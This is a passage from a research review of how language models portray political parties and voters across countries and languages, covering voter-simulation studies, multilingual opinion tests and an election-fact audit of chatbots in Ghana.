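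In his pilot with source documents, one model rescored 117 combinations of party and scale using party platforms, charters and speeches. The new scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with those it had given from training. They differed by 3.7 points on average, and 44% of them moved by 3 points or more. By comparison, two different models that both answered from training differed by only about 2 points, and adding definitions moved a model's scores by 1.8 points. The close agreement within the panel therefore reflects what the models learned in training, which may be quite different from what the parties' own documents say.

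The pilot doesn't show which scores are more accurate. Documents record what a party says about itself, while training text also covers what it has done and what its opponents say about it, so some scores may have moved because the model was measuring something different. The pilot also used only one model and a small sample. Benoit and Laver prefer documents because other researchers can check a score against the text it came from. That isn't possible for the many Middle Eastern parties that never publish a programme.

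### What local raters would add

People who know a country's politics well can provide an outside check. They have read the local press, heard the speeches and seen what parties did in office, so they are less likely than another model to repeat the panel's mistakes. Gara plans to have them score the parties using the same definitions, without seeing the models' answers. They couldn't decide which Syrian regime the scale should refer to, but they could show which reading is natural to people who live there.

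V-Dem already works this way for its ratings of democracy. About two-thirds of its country experts are nationals or residents of the country they rate, according to V-Dem's *Organization Management v16*. V-Dem typically uses five experts for each country and year. To make their scores comparable, it also has them rate the same invented cases, as the Chapel Hill experts did. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) lists this method as "anchoring vignettes". Some experts also rate more than one country, which helps link the scales.

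Aydogan's survey could serve as a partial check in the meantime, though Gara's paper does not use it. The survey covers at most about five parties per country, and only those in parliament at the time. Aydogan found the experts through an academic association, think tanks and leading journals, so they may rely on some of the same English-language sources as the models.

The survey also left out Syria, Libya, Yemen and Palestine because of conflict or state failure. Gara expects to have difficulty too, with raters hardest to find for defunct parties and in war zones, where asking local people for their judgement can put them in danger. For those parties he would rely on scores that a model bases on cited documents.

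## Simulated voters outside the United States

Most countries that hold elections publish the results, even where nobody has coded the parties' programmes, so researchers can test what a model has learned about parties' supporters by having it simulate voters and comparing the simulated votes with the real ones.

Studies of simulated voters start with real people from a survey or census and turn each one into a persona. For example, *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 European Parliament elections. One persona was a 28-year-old German woman with a university education who lived in a big city, placed herself on the centre-left and tended to trust the European Union. The prompt listed the main German parties and asked the model whether she would vote and, if so, for which party.

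A person's vote is much easier to predict from some personas than from others. Age, sex and education are weak predictors, and left–right views are a stronger one. In some studies, the persona also includes the party the person identifies with, which is often the party they vote for, so a model can score well even if it has learned little about the country.

### Scoring people and totals

Individual accuracy is the percentage of people whose vote the model predicts correctly. The vote-share error is the average gap, in percentage points, between each party's simulated and real share of the vote.

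A model can predict vote shares correctly while getting many individual voters wrong. Suppose 56 of 100 voters chose candidate A and 44 chose B. If the model assigns 18 of A's voters to B and 18 of B's voters to A, it still predicts 56 to 44, but its accuracy on individual voters is only 64%.

Accuracy and vote-share error both depend on the number of parties. A random guess is right 50% of the time with two parties and about 17% of the time with six, so accuracy tends to fall as parties are added. Vote-share error also tends to shrink, because it averages the same mistakes over more parties. If a model gives 20% of the votes to the wrong party, the average error is 20 points with two parties and 4 points with ten.

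A fairer comparison sets each country's accuracy against a baseline for that country:

share of possible gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, used GPT-3.5 to predict the votes of 1,905 Germans in the 2017 federal election. Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025), in *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, used another version of the model to predict votes in the 2020 American presidential election and the 2021 Chilean presidential run-off.

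| Election | Accuracy | Random guess | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2020 | 87% | 50% | 74% |
| Chile 2021 | 64% | 50% | 28% |
| Germany 2017 | 46% | 17% | 35% |

Germany has the lowest accuracy, but its adjusted score is higher than Chile's. Another reasonable baseline is to always guess the winner, who took about 33% of the vote in Germany and 56% in Chile. With that baseline, the adjusted scores are almost equal, at 19% for Germany and 18% for Chile. The studies used different prompts and personas, so these figures illustrate the effect of the baseline and are not a ranking of the countries.

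Giving the same answer every time can be hard to beat, as it was for the Japanese and South Korean parties. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models play members of the parliament in 47 votes. The best model scored 0.793 out of 1, compared with 0.666 for answering "for" every time.

### Party loyalty in Germany

The German personas included views on immigration and inequality, a left–right position and any party the person identified with. GPT-3.5 predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left party, and too few for the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Its predictions for the two largest parties were about right.

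Von der Heyde and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for each party, which combines the share of the model's predictions for that party that are correct with the share of the party's real voters that the model identifies. If a model predicts that 20 people voted for the AfD, is right about 10 of them and misses 40 other AfD voters, its F1 score for the AfD is about 0.29. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.3 for both the AfD and the FDP, compared with 0.6 for the Christian Democrats.

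An ordinary statistical model given the same information about each person scored above 0.5 for both the AfD and the FDP. It had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to these respondents' answers. Still, its scores suggest that the personas contained useful information that GPT-3.5 did not use.

GPT-3.5 relied heavily on party identification to predict votes, but only about half of the people who voted for the AfD or the FDP identified with the party they chose. In the survey, people who wanted less immigration were less likely to vote Green and more likely to vote for the AfD, but GPT-3.5's predictions reproduced only the Green pattern.

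The German press covers the AfD heavily, so a lack of text about the party is unlikely to explain why models sometimes understate its support. Text about its less typical voters may be scarcer. Models also do not always understate the party's support. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of German respondents, while only 15% reported voting for it. However, recommending a party is a different task from predicting a vote.

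### The United States and Chile

The American and Chilean votes were both contests between two main candidates, so the number of parties cannot explain a difference in accuracy. Abeliuk and colleagues also used the same models and English prompt for both countries. The prompt included five solved examples and an instruction to explain the reasoning. The personas covered age, sex, region, education, religion, ideology and party sympathies.

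| Model | US accuracy | Chile accuracy | US similarity | Chile similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85% | 62% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 64% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Llama 13B | 88% | 69% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 84% | 54% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 92% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Similarity measures how closely the predicted vote shares match the real ones within social groups, where 1 is a perfect match. It differed little between the countries, but accuracy in predicting individual votes was 19 to 30 points lower in Chile. The models therefore often mispredicted how individual Chileans voted, even though the vote shares they predicted for Chilean groups were roughly correct.

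Abeliuk and colleagues attribute the gap to training data dominated by text about the United States. They used a random forest, a standard statistical method, to check whether Chileans' votes are harder to predict from their backgrounds. It predicted votes almost equally well in both countries.

That check is weaker than it looks, because the researchers trained and tested the random forest on the same people. A flexible method can memorise individual respondents, so a score of 90% doesn't show how well background predicts the vote of a Chilean outside the training data. On a question about abortion, the random forest scored 97% in Chile and only 70% in the United States. Chileans' views on abortion are unlikely to be that much more predictable than Americans', so the scores probably reflect differences between the datasets.

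Weaker political loyalties could still explain part of the gap in accuracy. Across three Chilean questions, the odds that Llama predicted a person's answer correctly were about three times as high for people on the left or right as for people with no political identity. Predictions would therefore be less accurate in a country with many unaligned voters, even if it were as well documented as the United States.

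The election's recency is a less likely explanation. GPT-3.5's training text ended before the Chilean run-off, but GPT-4's continued well past it, and GPT-4 did no better.

The researchers also trained a Llama model further on two other rounds of the Chilean survey. Accuracy on the run-off rose only from 69% to 71%, and similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.75. A lack of Chilean text could still be the main problem, because the added data contained no information about the run-off, and survey answers are a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

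This is the best matched of the comparisons between the United States and another country, and its result is in the direction expected from thin documentation. But it covers only one pair of countries, and all the models are now old.

### Twenty-seven countries in 2024

The European study covered every EU member state. Its personas were based on 26,047 respondents to a Eurobarometer survey from May and June 2023, a year before the election. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 completed the task, but Mistral 7B could not follow the instructions.

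GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83% in the European elections, but actual turnout was 49%. It correctly predicted the winner in 11 of the 27 countries, and its vote shares were off by 7 to 15 points on average. Its errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. In Germany, it underestimated support for the far right, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024).

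Predictions of both turnout and vote shares were least accurate for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern. Polish, Czech and Slovak parties get less coverage online than German or French ones, so this is the pattern we would expect if thin documentation makes predictions less accurate.

A simpler explanation for the turnout result is that the model predicted high turnout almost everywhere, so its errors were bound to be largest where few people voted. In Croatia, for instance, only about 21% of voters took part. A model with no information about any of the countries would produce the same pattern.

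The vote shares are harder to dismiss, but the countries also differ in how many parties compete, how often voters switch and how many parties are new. Von der Heyde and colleagues write that better forecasts should account for several of these factors. For example, the prompt named Germany's new Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, but a model can't infer who will vote for a party from its name alone. Some respondents may also have changed their minds since the survey.

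The researchers repeated the test with demographics alone, leaving out political interest, left–right position and views on the EU. The predictions got worse, whichever language the prompt was in. Predicting votes from demographics requires information about which social groups support which parties in that country. When attitudes are included, a model can match a right-wing person to a right-wing party almost anywhere, so the forecast improves but is a weaker test of what the model has learned about the country.

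### A small error in the Czech Republic

A Czech study reached a much smaller error with less information about each person. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2021 parliamentary election using personas based on 3,880 survey respondents. The personas were written in Czech and covered demographics, living standard and interest in politics, but not party or ideology. The best of four OpenAI models had an average vote-share error of about 2.5 percentage points, similar to the last polls before the election.

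One reason may be that the result was in the models' training text, which ran until at least October 2023, two years after the election. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the result directly, its error was only 0.5 points. The European study was done before the election, so the models could not have learned the result from their training text.

The way the researchers counted votes probably helped too. They asked for probabilities instead of a single choice, and weighted each person's vote by the chance that the person would turn out:

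vote weight for a party = chance of voting × chance of choosing that party

Suppose a model gives every person a 60% chance of choosing party A, 30% for B and 10% for C. If researchers assign each person's vote to the most likely party, A gets every vote. If they count the probabilities as fractions of a vote, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Counting only the most likely party can therefore leave small parties with no votes even when the model's probabilities are correct.

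How support for one party relates to support for another is better evidence of what the models had learned. In GPT-4o's predictions, people likely to support the centre-right coalition Spolu were also likely to support the alliance of the Pirates and Mayors (correlation 0.76). People likely to support that alliance were unlikely to support ANO, the populist party of Andrej Babiš (correlation −0.81). Real municipal results show the same two blocs, which a model could not derive from the national totals alone.

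Neruda and colleagues point out that Czech elections generate thousands of articles linking parties to social groups. These links are well documented in Czech, even though it has far fewer speakers than German or French. Their study is therefore weak evidence about countries where nobody publishes such articles.

GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, failed at the task. It gave 61% of the personas no chance of voting, which GPT-4.1 never did with the same personas. Some small models also failed when placing European parties.

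### Vanishing candidates in South Korea

Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, created 5,000 simulated voters from census data and used surveys to give each a political orientation. Four models then generated the voters' choices, in Korean, for six elections between 2017 and 2025. The main model was Qwen3-30B, from China. Another, EXAONE 4.0 from the South Korean company LG, was trained on much more Korean text.

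When Qwen3 and EXAONE simulated South Korean voters from a short prompt that gave only demographics, the voters whom Kang classed as moderates chose the progressive side 82% of the time. The average vote-share error was 36.8 points. With a longer prompt, these figures fell to 59% and 7.1 points. The longer prompt included each voter's politics, the parties that conservatives and progressives tend to like, and a statement that moderates were about equally likely to vote for either side. Much of the improvement may therefore come from facts about South Korea that Kang supplied.

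Both prompts produced the right winner in seven of ten tests, so naming the winner says little about the quality of a simulation.

Even with the longer prompt, Qwen3's simulated voters almost never chose one of the major candidates in the 2017 presidential election. Kang then rewrote the description of the race to list the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo first, describe his promises in as much detail as those of the two main candidates, and present the election as a three-way contest.

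| Candidate | Real share | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Jae-in (progressive) | 41.1% | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| Hong Joon-pyo (conservative) | 24.0% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| Ahn Cheol-soo (centrist) | 21.4% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Yoo Seung-min (centre-right) | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Sim Sang-jung (left) | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The average error fell from 13.3 to 5.1 points. Kang concludes that the framing of the race mattered more than the model's knowledge of Ahn. But the rewriting changed the order, the information and the description of the contest at once, and Kang knew the real result when choosing the new wording. The extra detail about Ahn's promises also supplied information the model may have lacked, so missing knowledge could still explain part of the original error.

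EXAONE mentioned Ahn in only 0.7% of its explanations, but nearly always chose him when it did. Qwen3 mentioned him in 10.6%, but usually chose someone else when it did. Ahn won a fifth of the national vote, and EXAONE was trained on a large amount of Korean text, so it is unlikely to have left him out for lack of text about him.

The models also sometimes overestimate third candidates. When Kang added Lee Jun-seok to the simulation of the 2025 presidential race, three models gave him between 13.8% and 31.8% of the vote. He actually received 8.3%.

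The simulations also understated how much South Koreans' votes differ by region and sex. In the parliamentary elections, the models' average prediction for the Democratic Party in South Jeolla, one of its strongholds, was about 30 points too low. A 2022 exit poll found a 25-point gap in support for the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol between men and women in their twenties, but the best simulations produced a gap of only 6 to 7 points. By contrast, the American survey simulations mostly exaggerated the differences between partisans.

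Training on more Korean text changed the direction of the errors but did not clearly reduce them. In a two-candidate version of the 2025 race, Qwen3 overestimated the progressive Lee Jae-myung by 12 points, while EXAONE, the model trained on more Korean text, overestimated the conservative Kim Moon-soo by 17. Across the five national elections, the average error was 7.8 points for EXAONE and 6.5 for Qwen3. EXAONE did better in the 2022 local elections, where it named the winning party in 15 of 17 regions, compared with 10 for Qwen3.

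The age of the election does not explain the errors either. Qwen3's largest error was for 2017, the oldest election, and its smallest was for 2022. Its error was 7.1 points for the 2025 election, held after the model's first release.

Some failures came from the way Kang set up the vote. Qwen3 picked the wrong winner in both parliamentary elections when it had to choose between unnamed party candidates. When Kang gave it the real candidates in each district for the 2024 election, it correctly put the Democratic Party ahead, but by 124 seats to 118 instead of 155 to 86.

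Kang also tried correcting the votes with weights learned from other elections. This reduced the average error of the four models combined only from 6.1 to 5.8 points, and the corrected forecast predicted one fewer winner correctly. The method needs reliable past results, which a country with new parties may not have.

### Designs that separate the causes

Each of the rival explanations calls for a different comparison:

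| Possible cause of a poor prediction | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More parties | Elections with the same number of candidates |
| Weaker links between background and vote | A statistical model for each country, tested on people it was not fitted to |
| New parties or a recent election | The same country before and after the training text ends |
| A remembered result inflating the score elsewhere | Only elections held after the training text ends |
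| Thin documentation | The same voters and election, with models that differ only in how much local text they learned from |

The American and Chilean comparison holds the number of candidates fixed, and the European study rules out the possibility that the models remembered the results. Kang's comparison of Qwen3 with EXAONE comes closest to directly testing the effect of documentation, but the two models also differ in design and later training. None of the studies combines these controls.

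Presidential run-offs would allow a stronger test, because countries with very different amounts of coverage hold them, including France, Chile and Liberia. Each run-off has two candidates, and researchers could collect the models' predictions before the vote. They would still need a survey in each country to measure how well voters' backgrounds predict their choices.

A model that predicts votes incorrectly may still contain the relevant information. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of seven models as they processed voter personas from six countries, including Canada, Germany and New Zealand. They used parties' published positions to find the parts of each model associated with each party, then measured how strongly each persona activated those parts. The vote shares estimated from these activations were often closer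 to survey results than the models' own answers were, particularly for personas described by age, education or employment.

Some of that improvement may come from the party positions the researchers used to find the signals, but it still suggests that models can hold information about voters that does not appear in their answers. Ball and colleagues tested only well-documented countries, so it is unknown whether the same is true for countries with little written about them.

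## The same political question in different languages

Asking a model about the same Malawian party in Chichewa and in English would isolate the effect of language, but researchers have mostly compared the political opinions that models express in different languages. They give a model the same statements in several languages, record whether it agrees, and compare its answers across languages or with those of a population or party.

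These studies measure the model's own opinions, which are only indirect evidence of how it describes a party. A model that supports a higher minimum wage in German and opposes it in English may still describe the Social Democrats' policy the same way in both. A party's recorded position is also the same in every language, whereas an opinion question has no correct answer. Different answers may be reasonable, since someone who asks in Norwegian whether taxes are too high is probably asking about Norway.

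### Does the local language bring answers closer to local opinion?

The design goes back to Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave one chatbot model from the AI company Anthropic 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, a dataset they called GlobalOpinionQA. They then compared the probability the model assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose that answer. In English, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak those languages, and in Russian it still answered more like Americans than like Russians.

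Naming a country had more effect, but it could produce a caricature. When asked in English how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%. About 31% of Russians chose that answer.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about language in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked eight newer models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions, using the survey's own translations. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the percentages match the survey exactly. They tested each model on ten countries with three kinds of prompt, and using the local language improved the score in over 82% of the 240 cases. The gains were small. With the plainest prompt, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837 for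 China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person helped about as much as asking in Chinese.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues counted any improvement over English as a success, while Durmus and colleagues also looked at whose opinions the answers resembled most. A model's answers can move slightly towards Russian opinion and still be closer to American opinion. The studies also used different models, translations and ways of extracting answers.

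Liu and colleagues also compared 66 countries in English. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for countries such as the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and lowest for countries such as Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). The researchers suggest that a scarcity of text explains the low scores, but the model also scored surprisingly high for Mongolia. Some countries' opinions are close to the world average, so a model that gives average answers will match them without any information about the country. In the researchers' comparison, the world average matched opinions better than the model did for Mongolia and Chile, as well as for Egypt and Myanmar.

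### Western European languages

Differences between well-resourced languages may be small. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They tested whether 15 models gave stable answers when the prompt changed, and kept the six that passed at least half the tests. The six models' overall left–right stance did not differ significantly between English and any other language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

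Matching answers could still be a coincidence, so the researchers trained two models on examples built only from English-language party manifestos, rewarding either left-wing or right-wing answers. Both models' political opinions shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. This is good evidence that political opinions carry over from English, at least in small models and closely related languages.

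Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found more variation between German and English. They gave open models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 election, in German and in an English translation by native speakers. They converted each model's agreement with the parties into an imaginary parliament and measured how far its average seat was from the centre. On this scale, 100% would mean that every seat belonged to the party at one end. The models averaged 13.5% to the left in German and 15.0% in English. Changing the language shifted individual models by 3.5 points on average, but in different directions. Model size mattered more, with the smallest models averaging 9% to the left and the largest 22%.

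The answer format may explain part of the disagreement. Exler and colleagues allowed "neutral" as an answer, and one model, Simplescaling S1, chose it 21 times in German and never in English. Weeber and colleagues reduced every answer to "agree" or "disagree", so a change from "yes" to "neutral" could not appear in their results. Exler and colleagues also used only one wording per language, so another German wording might have changed the answers just as much.

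### Swiss referendums in four languages

The Swiss government explains each national referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has only about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages, and how often it voted yes in each.

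| Model | Same answer in all four | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
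| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant differences between languages. Llama's outlier was Italian, which has far more text than Romansh. Mistral's was mainly Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so its 82% yes share is based on about 28 votes. If every refusal counted as a no, the share would be about 48%, still well above the 17% in German.

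Grok and Qwen have the same consistency score, but Grok voted no on almost everything, so its votes would often match across languages by chance. If each model's votes in different languages were unrelated, Grok's would still match about 61% of the time and Qwen's about 12%. Qwen's score is therefore much better evidence that it treated the four texts alike.

A model could also look consistent because it has memorized the referendum results, which it can repeat in any language even if it reads Romansh poorly. GPT-5.4's votes in German matched the actual result in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the results for referendums held after a model's release, but there were few of these.

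German-speaking and French-speaking regions of Switzerland often vote differently, but the differences between the models' German and French answers did not correlate significantly with those regional differences (correlation of −0.23).

Language also affected whether a model answered at all. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German questions but only 54% of the Romansh ones, the opposite of what we would expect if low-resource text simply made models more cautious. Barmettler left Gemini out of the main comparison.

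### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring portrayal in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that wrote it and asked it to judge what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

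The researchers labelled each figure with political tags adapted from the Manifesto Project's categories, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. They averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags and subtracted the overall averages for that tag and language. The results therefore show which kinds of figure are described relatively favourably in a language, even if descriptions in that language are more positive in general.

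In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. In Russian, they favoured figures associated with Russia or the Soviet Union and with criticism of the West. In Chinese, they were more positive about figures who support China and more negative about its critics.

The company behind a model mattered too. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more highly than American models answering in English did, and rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less highly. Both language and company differ in that comparison, but American models answering in English also differed from each other. Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty.

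The language averages don't isolate the effect of language. Each model answered only in languages it supports, so the averages cover different sets of models. Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic, were at the conservative extreme, and their answers may account for some of the difference between Arabic and the other languages. The models also rated each description in its original language, so a model could write equivalent descriptions in Russian and English but rate their tone differently. Researchers could check for this by translating all the descriptions into one language and having the same raters score them.

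A favourable description may be accurate. Buyl and colleagues compared ratings with each other, not with a record of what each figure stood for, so their study cannot detect whether a model attributed the wrong positions to someone.

The study also excluded the people whose portrayals thin documentation should affect most. It included only figures with a Wikipedia summary in all six languages, and the researchers checked the models' descriptions against those summaries to remove cases of mistaken identity. African figures were underrepresented. The study therefore shows that the tone of a portrayal can vary even when a person is well documented in every language tested.

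Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the cause. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model answers. It also finds that the language of the prompt amplifies the bias. If that is right, adding more training text in a language might not remove the differences.

### Translation and wording

A translated statement may not mean the same thing as the original. In the European Values Study, respondents in Britain say whether employers should put British people ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. Versions for other countries name those countries' citizens instead, so a model may answer two versions differently because the questions differ. Translation errors may also affect some parties more than others, since Lerner and Yvon found that models translated radical-left speeches less well than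 centre-right ones.

Researchers can avoid translation by using texts written in each language, but then the questions differ. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models were on the centre-left or in the centre in all three countries, and slightly further right on economic questions in Spain. That shift could come from the Spanish language or from what the Spanish parliament votes on.

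A model may also change its answer when someone rephrases a statement within one language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the effects of both language and wording. They gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test, in English, Spanish and French, and repeated each statement four times. They then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations. Finally, they reworded the statements in all three languages by machine-translating them into German and back.

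The table shows how far each model's economic score moved when the language changed from English to Spanish. Positive numbers are shifts to the right.

| Model | Official translation | Machine translation | Reworded in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

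A new translation made little difference, although it changed 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. Rewording had a much larger effect. It removed GPT-3.5's shift to the right and produced shifts to the left in three models that had barely moved before. In English alone, rewording moved four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as many of the changes between languages.

Some language effects remained after rewording. GPT-3.5 was 4.8 points further right in French than in English with the official wording, and 2.6 points further right with the new wording. The newer OpenAI models moved left in French, so French did not shift all models in the same direction. A second questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but not always in the same models or the same direction.

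Levy Yeyati and colleagues also had the models take on five Argentine political identities when answering, including *peronista* and *macrista* (a supporter of former president Mauricio Macri). This is closer to portraying a party's supporters. Qwen-2.5 had shown no clear language effect in its own answers, but its Spanish and English answers differed clearly for two of the five identities. A model whose own answers seem stable across languages may therefore still portray the same supporters differently depending on the language. The study had no survey of real Peronists or Macri supporters to compare the answers with, so it can't show which language gave the more accurate portrait.

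In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) reduced the translation problem by using questions that survey organisers had translated and used in eight European languages. They changed the order of the answers, the labels (letters or numbers) and the last character of the prompt, but not the wording of the questions. Each question had 120 possible orders, which gave 5,760 versions in all. Of more than 30 models, only seven were consistent enough for the full set of 24 questions.

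The researchers then measured how much knowing the language reduced the uncertainty about a model's answer. With three possible outcomes (agree, neutral or disagree), the maximum uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Knowing the language removed 0.19 to 0.35 bits on average, and knowing the order of the answer options removed 0.21 to 0.26. Before any adjustment, order mattered slightly more than language for four of the seven models. Language mattered more for all seven only after the researchers adjusted for the different numbers of orders (120) and languages (eight).

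The effect of language also depended on the question. In every language, all seven models mostly rejected the idea that men have more right to a job than women. But their answers differed between languages on whether work should come before leisure and whether having children is a duty to society. Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made answers about discrimination uniform without affecting other values. If so, a test made up mainly of questions about equality would understate the effect of language on answers about other topics, such as family policy.

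### What is known about less-resourced languages

Most of these studies cover languages with enormous amounts of text. Weeber and colleagues expect a model to behave more as it does in English when a language has less training text, because the model has little else to draw on. A model might then answer in Chichewa with opinions it learned from English text, so matching answers in the two languages would be weak evidence that it had learned much from Chichewa sources.

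Wider comparisons give this idea limited support. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a study by Gurgurov and colleagues that used official translations of the Political Compass in 14 languages. Larger models tended to move towards the libertarian left, but in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian this shift was weak or absent, or went towards the centre or the authoritarian right instead. Larger models also showed more differences between languages than smaller ones. All four of these languages are better documented than Chichewa.

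A study by Helwe and colleagues used machine translation to cover 33 languages. Changing the language moved the models' positions about two and a half times as far as assigning them a different nationality. But machine translation is likely to be worst in the languages with the least text, so a larger shift in those languages could come from translation errors as easily as from the model.

The Swiss test avoids that problem, and its results for Romansh are mixed. GPT-5.4 and Claude voted almost the same way as in German, while Mistral often refused or voted differently. However, Barmettler supplied a summary of each proposal, so the test mainly shows how models handle Romansh text. Swiss politics is also well documented in German and French, and a model can draw on that information in whatever language it is asked. It would not have that help with a country that has little coverage in any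 language.

In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), Nadeem, Dras and Naseem tested less-resourced languages more directly. They adapted the Political Compass to Pakistan, had people check the translations into five Pakistani languages, and compared 13 models. This design can show whether a model's own positions change between those languages, but not whether the model describes Pakistani parties correctly.

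To test whether the language of a question affects how accurately a model describes a party's position, researchers would need to ask about the same party in English and in the local language, use several wordings in each, and score the replies against the party's recorded position. Questions about election facts come closer to this test than opinion questions, because they have the same correct answer in every language.

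## Election facts in English and in local languages

Civil society groups audit chatbots around elections by asking them factual questions, such as how to register to vote or when the polls close. They write a fixed list of questions in simple words an ordinary voter might use, translate it, put each question to several chatbots and grade the replies by hand.

An audit like this needs only a few people who read the language and know the election rules, not coded manifestos or an expert survey. It can therefore cover languages that most benchmarks leave out, such as Ga in Ghana and Wolof in Senegal, for which audits are the main evidence available.

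Most of the questions concern voting procedure, not parties. A chatbot that can't give the polling hours in Ga will probably describe a party badly in Ga too. Correct answers about procedure are weaker evidence that it describes parties well, because an election commission publishes the rules in one official place, while a small party's positions may be scattered across a few speeches.

### Ghana

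The widest gaps between languages appear in Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots*, an audit of four chatbots shortly before Ghana's general election of 7 December 2024. The organisation and a Ghanaian group, DAI-Africa, asked each chatbot the same eleven questions once in each of five languages: English, Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga. The questions covered matters such as the election date, registration and whether Ghanaians abroad could vote by post, and none was about a party.

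ChatGPT answered 73% of the questions correctly in English, 18% in Akan and none in Ga. Claude answered 55% correctly in English and 82% in both Akan and Dagbani, but only 36% in Ewe and none in Ga. The published percentages imply these totals:

| Chatbot | Correct in English | Correct in the four Ghanaian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 of 11 | 22 of 44 |
| ChatGPT | 8 of 11 | 5 of 44 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 6 of 11 | 5 of 44 |
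| Gemini | 0 of 11 | 0 of 44 |

Gemini refused 73% of the questions and got none of the others fully right. The audit gives Copilot's overall score as 24% in one place and 20% in another. The table uses 20%, which fits the published total for the four chatbots.

ChatGPT got eight answers right in English and none in Ga. The election and the questions were the same in every language, so a lack of information about Ghana can't explain the gap. A shortage of Ga text could, but the grading may have contributed. The graders treated poor fluency as a kind of inaccuracy, so a reply with the right facts in garbled Ga may have lost marks.

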